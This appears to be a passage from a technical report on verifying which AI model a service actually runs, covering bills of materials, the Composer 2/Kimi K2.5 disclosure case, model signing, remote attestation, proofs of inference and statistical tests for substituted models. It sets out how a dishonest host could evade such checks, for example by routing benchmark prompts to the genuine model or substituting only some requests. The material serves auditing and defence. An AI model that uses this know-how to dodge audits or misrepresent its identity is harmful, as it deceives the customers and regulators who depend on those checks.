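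SPDX was slower to cover the hosting service. In January 2026, it released a test version of its 3.1 specification, which extends the format to services, hardware and operations, and warned that some features might change before the final release (SPDX, 2026). According to *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026), the new version also increases the number of ways to describe a relationship between two items from 59 to 76.

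Now suppose the customer moves from Host A to Host B, which runs the same R1 files.

| Line in the record | G7 element | Host A | Host B | Changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Model name | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | No |
| Developer | Model producer | DeepSeek | DeepSeek | No |
| Base model | Model description | DeepSeek-V3-Base | DeepSeek-V3-Base | No |
| File hash | Model hash value | 5f0c… | 5f0c… | No |
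| Training data | Dataset elements | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| Endpoint | System data flow | Host A's | Host B's | **Yes** |
| Inference software | Infrastructure software | vLLM | SGLang | **Yes** |
| Filters | Security controls | Input and output | None | **Yes** |
| Prompt logs | System data usage | Kept for 30 days | Not kept | **Yes** |
| System prompt | None | Host A's own | None | **Yes** |
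| Server country | None | United States | Germany | **Yes** |
| Cache precision | None | 16 bits | 4 bits | **Yes** |

An assessor can see from the matching hashes that both hosts claim to use the same files. Earlier tests of those files on a bare server still apply, but the assessor has to repeat any test that depended on Host A's filter. The privacy assessment also has to start again, since the retention period and the governing law have changed.

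If Host B had made its own 4-bit copy of R1, the hash would change too, and DeepSeek's original would become an ancestor of the new model. The assessor would then need to retest refusals, because some 4-bit builds refuse much less often than the original.

The hosts put "unknown" for the training data because DeepSeek hasn't published it. CISA wants suppliers to distinguish information they don't have from information they are withholding, so if DeepSeek wrote the record itself, it should put "withheld".

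### What Cursor's customers were not told

On March 19, 2026, Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, launched a coding model called Composer 2. In a letter to Anysphere, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) note that the company said it had made the model by further training "a base model" but didn't name the base.

A developer known as Fynn identified Composer 2's base model within hours. He routed Cursor's traffic through a program on his own computer and found a model name that began "kimi-k2p5-rl", according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model and soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well. The company confirmed the model's origin, and co-founder Aman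 Sanger called the omission "a miss".

According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company trained Kimi K2.5 further on a large dataset consisting mostly of code, then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks in simulated Cursor sessions. A Cursor executive estimated that the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total computing power used to create Composer 2.

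According to a Moonshot AI statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI's training and inference platform under an authorised commercial partnership, so Moonshot was not the host. VentureBeat nevertheless suggests that the launch may not have met the licence's attribution requirements.

A complete G7-style record at launch would have named Kimi K2.5 in the lineage, Moonshot AI and Anysphere as producers, and Fireworks AI in the description of the data flow. A customer with a policy on Chinese models could have applied it on the first day. A customer worried only about prompts reaching Moonshot would have seen that another company was running the model. Customers could also have checked the licence.

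The lineage would have been more useful than the hash here. A company could have found Composer 2 in its records by searching the ancestors for "Kimi K2.5", but not by searching for the hashes of Moonshot's files, because further training had changed the weights.

If Composer 2's base model had been named, testers would have known which behaviours to look for, such as political slant. But customers still could not have known how much of the base model's behaviour remained without tests. Tests of R1's distilled version suggest that behaviours fade at different rates, so Cursor's share of the computing power is a poor guide.

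In their letter of April 29, the House committees asked Anysphere about both the model and the service. They wanted to know why it had chosen Kimi K2.5 and whether anyone had checked the weights for backdoors. They also asked which companies processed users' code, where their servers were, and what each contract allowed them to keep. A G7-style record would have named the base model and could have named the companies, but it has no element for server location and would cover retention only through a link to other documents.

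The committees also wrote to Airbnb, which had publicly disclosed that it uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) raises concerns about the security of Airbnb customers' data but doesn't mention who hosts the model. Without knowing the host, one can infer very little about where the data goes from the weights' Chinese origin. The investigation was still under way at the end of July, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026).

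### Why an accurate list can still mislead

Some laws require technical documentation about AI systems, but the G7 guidance adds no duties and describes its elements as "not mandatory". Even after May 2026, it would not have required Anysphere to disclose its base model.

The supplier also writes the record, and it has the most reason to omit the most damaging facts. The House committees' letter cites accusations by American AI companies that Moonshot and two other Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with American models. If Moonshot trained Kimi on such material, an honest lineage entry would list the American models as teacher models, but a company that had obtained the material by fraud would be unlikely to include them.

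A digital signature on the record shows who signed it and that nobody has altered it since, but the signer may have made a mistake or lied. For ordinary software, CISA suggests using tools that analyse the finished program to detect unlisted components. A customer of a hosted model can't run such tools because the model's files are on someone else's servers.

Even a truthful bill of materials shows only what the supplier built the system from. *Driving AI Transparency*, a policy memo from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), points out that it can't fully capture how a system behaves at a particular moment (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026). A perfect list would have shown the correct weights throughout Anthropic's server faults in 2025. xAI's faulty code update for Grok was active for less than a day, so customers would probably have received a revised list too late to act on it.

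A hash in the record identifies the file that a host claims to run. Proving that the host has loaded that file requires other methods, such as remote attestation.

### Proposals for a required record

Friedman previously led work on software bills of materials at CISA and another US agency. He and Leiserson argue that a voluntary list can't serve as a minimum. They think some G7 elements, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently. They also object that the G7 agencies didn't involve a wide enough range of companies and researchers.

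They offer a starting list of 21 fields, 12 for datasets and nine for models. Two of the model fields would have helped in the Cursor case. "Model origin" names the organisation that first created the model, while "model supplier" names the one that provided it, so a host or distributor can't easily pass for the developer.

None of the 21 fields covers filters, retention, system prompts or server location, which is a serious gap for anyone comparing hosts. Friedman and Leiserson would combine the list with a full SBOM for the surrounding software, but that would still omit most of a host's policies. They think descriptions of guardrails need more work before anyone can standardise them. Their caution is reasonable, since vaguely defined fields tend to get vague answers, but it delays recording the information that changes most when a model moves to another host.

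The memo mainly proposes developing the standard and the demand for it together. A neutral nonprofit would bring together developers, cloud companies, researchers and customers to agree on the fields. The sample legislation gives a government official almost two years: 540 days to finalise the list, then another 180 to start changing procurement rules so that contracts for AI systems require such a record.

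In the meantime, governments and companies could require suppliers to keep an internal inventory of their models, datasets, software, tools and services. Suppliers wouldn't have to share the inventory, but they would have to use it to answer questions about newly discovered risks. The payment card industry already has a similar rule for software components. The requirement could start immediately, but customers would have to trust that the inventory exists and is accurate. The memo's remedies for this problem are contract law, penalties for false claims and outside certification.

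A record that customers can see would strengthen their legal position. If Host B listed an output filter and an audit found none, the mismatch itself could be a breach of contract, and the customer could prove the breach without waiting for a harmful answer.

There is little evidence that companies use these records, and Friedman and Leiserson's memo describes practical use as "nascent". They report that several companies sell tools for creating the records and that at least two open-source projects offer such tools. They also know of more than one large contractor that claims to keep such records internally. The tools show that suppliers expect demand, but not how many AI products come with a record or how complete those records are.

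Cursor became more open after the dispute, naming Kimi K2.5 as the base model when it announced Composer 2.5. Customers could read this in a forum post, but a company checking hundreds of products for Kimi models would need the same information in a format its software could search.

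## Signatures and attestation: showing which weights are running

Suppose a host's bill of materials lists DeepSeek-R1 with the hash 5f0c…. The customer sees only the text the service returns, so they have to trust the host that its servers have loaded that file. To connect the developer's files to a running service, the customer needs proof of who published the files, a record of any conversion since then, and evidence from the machine that runs them.

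### Signing a set of files

A hash depends on every byte of a file. With SHA-256, the usual method, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. But an attacker who can replace the weights on a download page can often replace the hash printed beside them. Publishers can address this with a digital signature, which they create with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which can't create signatures.

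The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard way to do this for models, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. The signing program hashes every file in the set, writes the hashes into a list called a manifest, and signs the list:

manifest = {(name₁, H(file₁)), …, (nameₙ, H(fileₙ))}

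signature = Sign(private key, manifest)

To verify the model, a user recomputes each file's hash, compares it with the manifest, and checks the signature. One signature could cover all 118 files of the Kimi K3 download. It is stored in a separate file, so the model files don't change.

Signing would expose the doctored chat templates that Fogel and colleagues built, but only if the user knows whose signature to expect. A re-uploader could sign the doctored file too, and the signature would be valid for the re-uploader's identity. Sigstore, a signing service, lets publishers sign with an existing login instead of managing a key. In Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the command for verifying a model includes the signer's expected identity and the login provider that confirmed it.

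A signature is useful when one party passes model files to another. OpenSSF notes that the team that trains a foundation model generally isn't the one that deploys it. A third-party host or a self-hosting company can verify R1 before loading it, but an API customer can't because the files never leave the host.

There is little evidence of how many people sign or verify models. HiddenLayer, which helped write the specification, reports that two model hubs, NVIDIA's NGC catalogue and Google's Kaggle, are adopting it. Their adoption doesn't show what share of their models are signed or how many users check the signatures.

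A valid signature doesn't make a model safe. If DeepSeek had signed R1, the signature would have covered the Python code in the download and any backdoor in the weights. A thief may also be able to get a valid signature. Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that when a software registry signs whatever people upload, a release uploaded with a stolen login token gets the same signature as a genuine one.

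### Recording how a file came about

A signature ties a file to a key, while a provenance statement describes where the file came from. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a widely used provenance standard for ordinary software. According to Nesbitt, its build record includes the source repository, the exact version of the code and the workflow that built the program. These records usually use a format called in-toto, in which each statement contains a file's hash and a claim about the file.

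The same format can hold other claims about a model. In a discussion of the OpenSSF project on GitHub, the user ralphbean lists the model signature, a SLSA record of how the model was built, and a bill of materials. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the signature is packaged as an in-toto statement inside a signing envelope, which is itself inside a Sigstore bundle.

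These statements matter because a careful 8-bit copy of R1 and a deliberately poisoned one both have different hashes from the original, and the hashes don't show which copy is closer to it. A signed record can link a copy to the original by naming the file that went into each step.

| Step | What a signed statement could record | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Code version, base model, hashes of the data | That the data are harmless, or the list complete |
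| Fine-tuning | Hash of the starting weights, new data, settings | Which behaviours the training changed |
| Quantization | Hash of the input, program, number format | That the model still refuses as often |
| Release | Hashes of all files, publisher's identity | That the files are safe to use |

Outsiders can check quantization records more easily than training records. If the developer publishes the original weights and the quantization program always gives the same result, anyone can repeat the conversion and compare hashes. Repeating a large training run would cost far too much, and small rounding differences between machines would probably change the final weights anyway, so users mostly have to trust whoever signed the training record.

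An automated build service can record which workflow ran, so the developer doesn't have to enter the details by hand. But Nesbitt warns that an attacker who takes over a workflow whose identity serves as the publishing credential can use it to publish a malicious release.

ralphbean asks whether the OpenSSF project's model signature should include hashes of the other statements. If it did, nobody could quietly remove an unfavourable statement, but the publisher would have to sign again to include results from evaluators who tested the model after its release.

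### From a file to a running machine

A host may hold a correctly signed copy of R1 and serve something else. Remote attestation gives the customer evidence about what the machine has loaded. It relies on a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor that the hardware isolates from the machine's operator. The process goes as follows:

1. The machine hashes each piece of software before running it, starting with the first one to load. A protected register combines the hashes. If the register holds *r*, adding component *c* changes it to H(*r* ‖ H(*c*)), where ‖ means joining two strings. Software can extend this record but can't reset it to a chosen value, so changing, omitting or reordering a component gives a different result.
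2. The graphics processor starts in a confidential mode and produces its own signed report.
3. The measured software loads the weights and hashes them.
4. The processor signs a statement containing the register values, the hash of the weights and a newly created public key. A random number from the customer can show that the statement is fresh.
5. The customer's software checks that the signature leads back to the chip maker, that the register values match software the customer accepts, and that the hash of the weights matches the signed release.
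6. The customer encrypts the prompt with the new public key. Only the attested machine can decrypt it, so the host can't show a genuine statement from one machine and send the prompt to another.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how confidential computing works across several chips. An Intel processor keeps a virtual machine in encrypted memory that the cloud operator can't read. The hardware also encrypts traffic between the Intel processor and the NVIDIA graphics processors, and among the graphics processors. A graphics processor releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds.

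The hash of the weights is weaker evidence than the register values. The hardware measures the software at launch, but weights are often too large to include in the startup image, so the software loads them afterwards. The hardware measurement therefore covers only the program, and the hash of the weights is only as reliable as that program. Someone has to read the program to confirm that it hashes the same file it runs and can't later swap in another.

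Attestation can also cover choices that a file hash misses. If the measured software includes the system prompt, the chat template and the cache precision, the host can't change them without changing the measurement. A customer who knew what to look for could then spot a 2-bit cache, which weakens refusals.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple uses attestation to protect requests its devices send to its cloud for AI processing. Each server contains a Secure Enclave, a separate security processor. According to an extract from Apple's security guide on ConductAtlas, the Secure Enclave protects keys, verifies the software at startup and attests to the server's software and configuration.

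Apple promises to publish the measurements of all code running on these servers in an append-only log. According to ComputerBase, it also promises to publish the software images, give researchers tools to analyse them, and pay for important findings. The Cloud Security Alliance explains that Apple devices communicate only with servers whose software is in the log. The phone therefore checks the statement automatically, which is important because few people would check one themselves.

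Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets two further requirements that attestation alone wouldn't meet. First, Apple's engineers must have no access that bypasses the privacy protections, even during a serious outage, and nobody may widen the engineers' access by loading more software on a running server. Second, an attacker must be unable to single out one user's data without attempting a broader attack on the system.

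The log makes it hard for Apple to run secret software on selected users' requests. It doesn't prevent Apple from publishing software with a flaw, which outside researchers would then have to find. Users also depend on Apple alone to make the chips, write the software and run the servers. In a public assurance report for the year to July 31, 2025, Apple (2025) asserts that its controls over the provisioning system were effective, but a user's phone can't verify that.

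Apple's commitments cover code, so they identify the model only if the measured software also fixes which weights it will load. To connect a safety test to Apple's service, an evaluator would need that link between software and weights as well as the log.

### What confidential hosting costs

Several groups have measured the slowdown on NVIDIA hardware by running the same models with confidential mode on and off.

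| Test | Hardware | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues, 2025 | H100 | 4–8%, less with larger batches |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | H100 | 15.0% and 17.5% for two models |
| Asad and Grunseid, 2026 | B200 | 1–3% when well configured |

The first row comes from *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025). The second is based on *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026), which reports losses of 17.7% and 21.1%. The table's figures differ because they divide the difference in speed by the normal speed, while the paper divides it by the slower, confidential speed.

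Configuration accounts for much of the range. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which would benefit from a low figure, but they also report penalties of 30–40% with standard software. They attribute this to a delay of about 12 microseconds for each command sent to the graphics processor in confidential mode. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per generation step, confidential mode made each step 2.41 times as long. Combining the commands into one reduced this to 1.04 times.

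Attestation itself seems to add little overhead once the service is running. *EnclaveX* (2026) found no inference overhead from its attestation layer beyond that of the confidential machine. None of these results measure security. Asad and Grunseid assume the protection works, and Wang and colleagues ran their tests with Secure Boot, one of the startup checks, switched off.

### Tying a test result to a deployed model

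A user who reads that a model passed a safety test ordinarily cannot confirm that the service runs the model the auditor tested. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running both the test and the service in trusted execution environments. The approach is meant for cases where the developer won't share its weights and the auditor won't share its questions.

First, the developer can load the full model into an enclave, which quantizes it and publishes a signed statement linking the two hashes. Next, the developer and the auditor each send encrypted files to a fresh enclave. The enclave runs the auditor's test on the model and publishes a statement that binds the hash of the model, the test code and the questions to the result. Neither side sees the other's files. Finally, the service loads the model into another enclave, which stops if the hash doesn't match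 the audited one. A user receives the answer with a statement covering

H(model) ‖ prompt ‖ answer ‖ audit result

The user can keep this statement and later show a regulator that the audited model gave a harmful answer.

The researchers tested the idea with a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no graphics processor. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

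| | Enclave, 4-bit | Ordinary processor, 4-bit | Graphics processor, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on MMLU, a knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Schnabl and colleagues report that the enclave costs 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor and 21.7 times as much as a graphics processor. The second figure doesn't match the prices, which are $5.80 for the enclave and $0.12 for the graphics processor, a ratio of about 48. The 21.7 figure compares the ordinary processor without an enclave to the graphics processor. Either way, most of the expense comes from the lack of a graphics processor. With confidential graphics processors, the researchers expect a total overhead as low as five times, and later measurements on NVIDIA hardware suggest it could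 be much lower.

The quantization step is a bigger concern than the cost. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could audit the quantized version, deploy the full model, and use the signed link between them to show that the audit is a valid approximation. The link proves that one file came from the other, but not that they behave alike. In their test, the 4-bit version scored 7.5 points lower on MMLU, partly because of a different context size, and Kadadekar found 4-bit builds whose refusal rates had fallen sharply. A safety audit should therefore test the exact version that the service will run.

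The software around the model has to match too. If the auditor tests the weights without a system prompt and the service adds one, the hash of the model is the same in both statements, so the user would also have to compare the measured software. If the auditor's questions are poor, the enclave will still certify the score, even though it is meaningless.

### What attestation can't show

Attestation depends on the chip maker's signing keys, so anyone who obtained one could sign false statements about any software. Hardware faults can have a similar effect. In 2025, researchers presented an attack that uses memory aliasing, in which two addresses lead to the same physical memory, to undermine the isolation enclaves depend on. Chip makers can respond with firmware updates, and customers can then reject statements from machines running the old version.

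Physical attacks are a particular problem for attestation because the host, which is the party the customer wants to check, usually keeps the machine in its own building. NVIDIA's documentation lists "Sophisticated Physical attacks" as outside the H100's protection, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. Attestation is therefore better at catching a host that is careless or cuts corners to save money than one prepared to tamper with its own hardware.

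Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware. Suppose there are *k* types of hardware, each with an independent chance *b* of being broken. If the customer insists that all *k* statements agree, a false result requires every type to fail, which has probability *bᵏ*. But secret weights and questions leak if any type fails, which has probability 1 − (1 − *b*)ᵏ. If, for illustration, *b* is 5% and there are three types, the chance of a false result falls from 5% to about 0.01%, while the chance of a leak rises from 5% to 14%. If the weights are open and the questions public, there is nothing to leak, so using several types is clearly worthwhile.

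The attestation doesn't cover software that runs outside the enclave. A host could attest the weights honestly and still use an unmeasured filter to block answers, or an unmeasured router to send some customers elsewhere. Encryption limits this, because a filter that has to read the prompt must either run inside the enclave or receive a copy from it. The same applies to logging. If the measured program sends every conversation to a database, the attestation is still valid, and only someone who reads the program will notice. Once a copy has left, the enclave can't show when the host deletes it.

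Developers can also use attestation to protect their weights from their own infrastructure. According to noze, Anthropic and Pattern Labs sketched a system in 2025 in which a key server releases decryption keys only to machines with the right measurements. Anthropic called it early work. Such a system controls where the weights can run, but customers learn nothing from it unless the developer shows them the attestation statements.

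### Proving the computation itself

A cryptographic proof of inference removes the need to trust the chip. The host publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights. With each answer, it sends a proof that the output came from running those weights on the customer's prompt. The customer can check the proof without having the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) proposes such proofs as a defence against routing services that secretly substitute a model and against attackers who tamper with its output.

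Until recently, proving that a particular model produced a reply took too long to be practical. *DiFR* cites an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days, plus 23 days for the commitments. That estimate multiplies the time for one pass through the model by 2,000. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes newer systems that prove a whole generated sequence at once. The host can also reuse its commitment to the weights.

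Two systems from late 2026 show how much less computation these proofs now need. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports proving inference on 4,096 tokens with Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. Anthropic built FlashProve with university and industry partners and tested it on the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick. The FlashProve figures below come from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

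| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Cost relative to ordinary inference | 41–50 times | 72–94 times |
| Tokens covered by one proof | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Size of the proof | 134.8 MiB | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check on one core or thread | 19 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Keeps the weights secret | No | Yes |

Solberg's overhead ratio compares Sable with his own inference program, while Anthropic's compares FlashProve with vLLM on eight H100 processors. Both systems still add thousands of times more overhead than confidential hardware, which adds a few per cent. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a method with less overhead that commits to a model's intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals a small sample of them. Its security depends partly on the assumption that different models produce distinguishable values, which is weaker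 than a cryptographic guarantee.

Proof systems differ in what they check. According to Solberg, whose system competes with it, FlashProve by default checks only one token, the most likely continuation of the text so far. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. If the host cuts a reply short, FlashProve accepts it as a shorter reply. Sable checks every generated token, the random choices and where the reply stops. But its proofs reveal some information about the weights, and about 20,000 of them would expose a closed model, so Sable suits open-weight models.

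The proofs also apply to a slightly different model. Ordinary inference rounds numbers in ways that depend on the hardware and the batch, so Sable uses exact integer arithmetic instead. The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B agrees with the original on the most likely token at only 86.3% of positions. For two Qwen3 models, scores on knowledge and mathematics tests stayed within 1.7 points. Those tests don't measure refusals, so a safety assessor should test the integer version separately, like any other quantized build.

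Sable's proof costs 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, or about $16 per million tokens. Customers could reduce the total cost by asking for proofs of only a random sample of answers after receiving them. If a host used the wrong model for 5% of requests, 60 random checks would catch it with probability 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. Proving one request in a thousand would add roughly 4–5% to the host's computing time. The host would still have to serve the integer version to everyone, because it couldn't know in advance which answers it would have to prove.

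## Detecting a substituted model from outside

A customer whose host offers neither attestation nor proofs has only the service's answers to go on. A host selling Llama 3.1 405B could run the much cheaper 70B version under the same name, and a single answer would rarely reveal it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, treat this as a statistical problem. Let *P*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the advertised model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and *Q*(*y* | *x*) the probability that the endpoint does. The auditor has to decide between two hypotheses:

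H₀: *Q* = *P* for every prompt (the host is honest)

H₁: *Q* ≠ *P* for some prompts (the host has substituted something)

H₁, the hypothesis that the host has substituted the model, also covers a quantized or fine-tuned copy of the right model. A false alarm occurs when the auditor flags an honest host, and a miss occurs when the auditor passes a host that has substituted the model. The power of a test is the probability that it catches a substitution, which is zero for a test that avoids false alarms by never flagging any host.

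A host can easily defeat the obvious checks. It can add a system prompt telling the model to call itself Llama, and it can recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model. Comparing answers word for word with those from a local copy doesn't work either. When Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several API services at a temperature of zero, none of the answers exactly matched the local copy's. Auditors therefore compare many answers statistically.

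### Comparing two samples of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare a host's answers with answers from a trusted copy of the model. Their main test works as follows:

1. The auditor picks some prompts, such as 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles to continue.
2. The auditor collects about ten answers to each prompt from the host and ten from the trusted copy, with the same settings.
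3. For any two answers to the same prompt, a program computes a similarity *k*, based on how many positions contain the same token or character.
4. The program combines the average similarities into one distance, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

   *D* = mean *k*(copy, copy) + mean *k*(host, host) − 2 × mean *k*(copy, host)

5. The program shuffles the labels "copy" and "host" many times and recalculates *D*. If few shuffles give a distance as large as the real one, the auditor flags the host.

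Suppose two answers from the copy match at 20% of positions, two from the host also match at 20%, but an answer from the copy and one from the host match at only 14%. Then *D* = 0.20 + 0.20 − 0.28 = 0.12. If the host ran the same model in the same way, all three figures would be about 20% and *D* would be close to zero.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine companies that served Meta's Llama models. They flagged 11 (35%), for less than a dollar per audit. Because endpoints commonly differ in numerical precision, they flagged one only if its outputs differed from those of both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of the weights. They flagged all of Perplexity's endpoints and none of Together AI's. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI.

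Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but its answers looked less varied than those from the original weights. A lower temperature could also cause this. If the host's answers matched each other at 35% of positions and matched the copy's answers at 22%, *D* would be 0.20 + 0.35 − 0.44 = 0.11, almost the same as in the first example. A large distance therefore doesn't prove that the host runs another model.

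The test can also miss real changes. When Cai and colleagues used it to look for 8-bit copies of smaller models, its detection rate was usually close to 5%, the rate at which it would wrongly flag an honest host.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the host. The auditor generates many answers to the same prompt locally, ranks them by how predictable their tokens are, and finds where the host's answer falls in that ranking. If the host runs the same model, every rank is equally likely. The auditor needs the weights, so the method works only for open models. The researchers didn't test it against a host that knows the method and reroutes only the prompts likely to produce unusual ranks.

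### Comparing token probabilities

Some APIs return the logarithm of each token's probability along with the text. An auditor with the weights can run the same prompt and answer through a local copy and compare the probabilities. A small gap, such as 0.62 on the host and 0.61 locally, suggests rounding, whereas repeated large gaps, such as 0.62 and 0.35, suggest different weights or settings. Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest check that uses only software, because even quantization shifts the probabilities.

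The main obstacle is access to token probabilities. In March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens, Together AI returned one, and Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock returned none. A dishonest host can stop providing probabilities, or provide genuine ones only when it suspects an audit. Probabilities also vary somewhat between processors and inference programs running identical weights, so the auditor has to allow for small differences.

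*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to monitor an endpoint over time by repeatedly requesting a single token and testing whether its average log probability has changed. This can detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. The auditor doesn't need the weights, because the test compares the endpoint with its own earlier outputs. For the same reason, the test can't detect a wrong model that the host has served since monitoring began.

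### When a host substitutes only some requests

A host can save money with less risk by sending only a fraction *ρ* of requests to a cheaper model *R*. Its answers then follow a mixture:

*Q* = (1 − *ρ*)*P* + *ρR*

The difference from the advertised model is *Q* − *P* = *ρ*(*R* − *P*). MMD squares this difference, so

*D*(*ρ*) = *ρ*² × *D*(1)

where *D*(1) is the distance when the host substitutes every request. At *ρ* = 10%, only 1% of the full distance remains. Random variation in *D* shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n* as the number of answers *n* grows, so the auditor needs about 1/*ρ*² times as many answers. Halving the substituted share makes the audit four times as large. In Cai and colleagues' experiment with larger Llama models, the test did no better than chance when 20% of the answers came from an 8-bit copy.

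An auditor can do better by looking for individual answers that the advertised model would almost never give. If a fraction *q* of the substitute's answers are such giveaways, the chance of seeing at least one in *n* answers is

1 − (1 − *ρq*)ⁿ

With *q* = 50%, an auditor needs 59 answers for a 95% chance of detecting substitution at *ρ* = 10%, and 119 at *ρ* = 5%. Halving *ρ* now only roughly doubles the number of answers needed. This advantage disappears if the advertised model also produces such answers fairly often.

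Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, try to detect substituted models by asking for random digits and strings. Models are bad at producing random output, and each has its own biases. The auditor first collects samples from a trusted endpoint, so the method doesn't require the weights. The last column of the table gives their median results for pairs of commercial models that the method could tell apart well.

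| Share substituted | Substitute's answers in 200 | Remaining MMD distance | Requests needed with random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80 | 16% | about 8 |
| 20% | 40 | 4% | about 16 |
| 10% | 20 | 1% | about 32 |
| 5% | 10 | 0.25% | about 64 |

These requests are enough to rank a mixed batch as more suspicious than an honest one 95% of the time. A practical audit has to set a threshold in advance, which takes more data. With 80 requests, such an audit detected 30% substitution 85% of the time on average, with a false alarm rate of 1.7%. Those figures exclude 54 of 272 model pairs that were too hard to distinguish. Many of these were closely related models, which a cheating host might well choose. The method also distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of hosts serving the same open-weight model, because their quantization and software differed.

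A host could also wait until the middle of a conversation to switch models. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) warns that the substitute can pick up the advertised model's identity from the earlier answers, which hides the switch. An audit made up of single-question conversations wouldn't test for this.

### How API-TAIL allows for honest differences

Honest hosts choose different temperatures, add system prompts and apply repetition penalties, usually without documenting it. An auditor who compares an endpoint with a single reference copy of the model can mistake any of these choices for a different model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether an endpoint is consistent with at least one of many legitimate setups.

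The method relies on the fact that a host's settings tend to shift all its answers together, while partial substitution adds individual answers that look odd under the advertised model. The auditor needs the advertised model's weights, but needs only text from the host.

1. The auditor runs each returned answer through a local copy of the model. For each token *t*, the copy gives the surprise *sₜ* (minus the logarithm of the token's probability), the expected surprise *Hₜ* and its variance *σₜ*². The answer's score is

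   *z* = Σ(*sₜ* − *Hₜ*) / √(Σ*σₜ*²)

If an answer has a total surprise of 48, an expected total of 30 and a total variance of 25, its score is 18/5 = 3.6.

2. The auditor finds the temperature, between 0.30 and 1.80, at which the scores of the whole batch add up as nearly as possible to zero. This removes most of the shift caused by the host's settings.

3. The auditor counts the answers that still score above 3.

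4. To set a threshold, the auditor generates answers locally under 16 to 19 legitimate setups, with different temperatures, repetition penalties, system prompts and precisions. For each setup, simulated audits show the count that honest batches stay within 95% of the time. The highest of these counts becomes the threshold.

With 200 answers, the auditor flags the host only if the number of answers scoring above 3 exceeds a threshold, which ranged from 5 to 8. At 10% substitution, about 20 of the 200 answers come from the other model.

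Mei and colleagues aimed for a false-alarm rate of at most 5% under each simulated setup when calibrating the test. They set a separate limit of 10% for every real endpoint because real hosts may use setups that the auditor didn't simulate. Across 26 apparently honest endpoints, 17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and nine serving Gemma-4-31B, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%.

To measure statistical power, they mixed real answers from substitute models with locally generated answers from the advertised one. Short answers had at most 30 tokens and long ones up to 400. The table gives the share of 200-answer audits that detected the substitution.

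| Advertised model, answer length | Substitute | *ρ* = 5% | *ρ* = 10% | *ρ* = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, short | Qwen3.6-27B from another company | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long | Qwen3.6-27B from another company | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long | Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B, short | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 29% | 89% | 100% |
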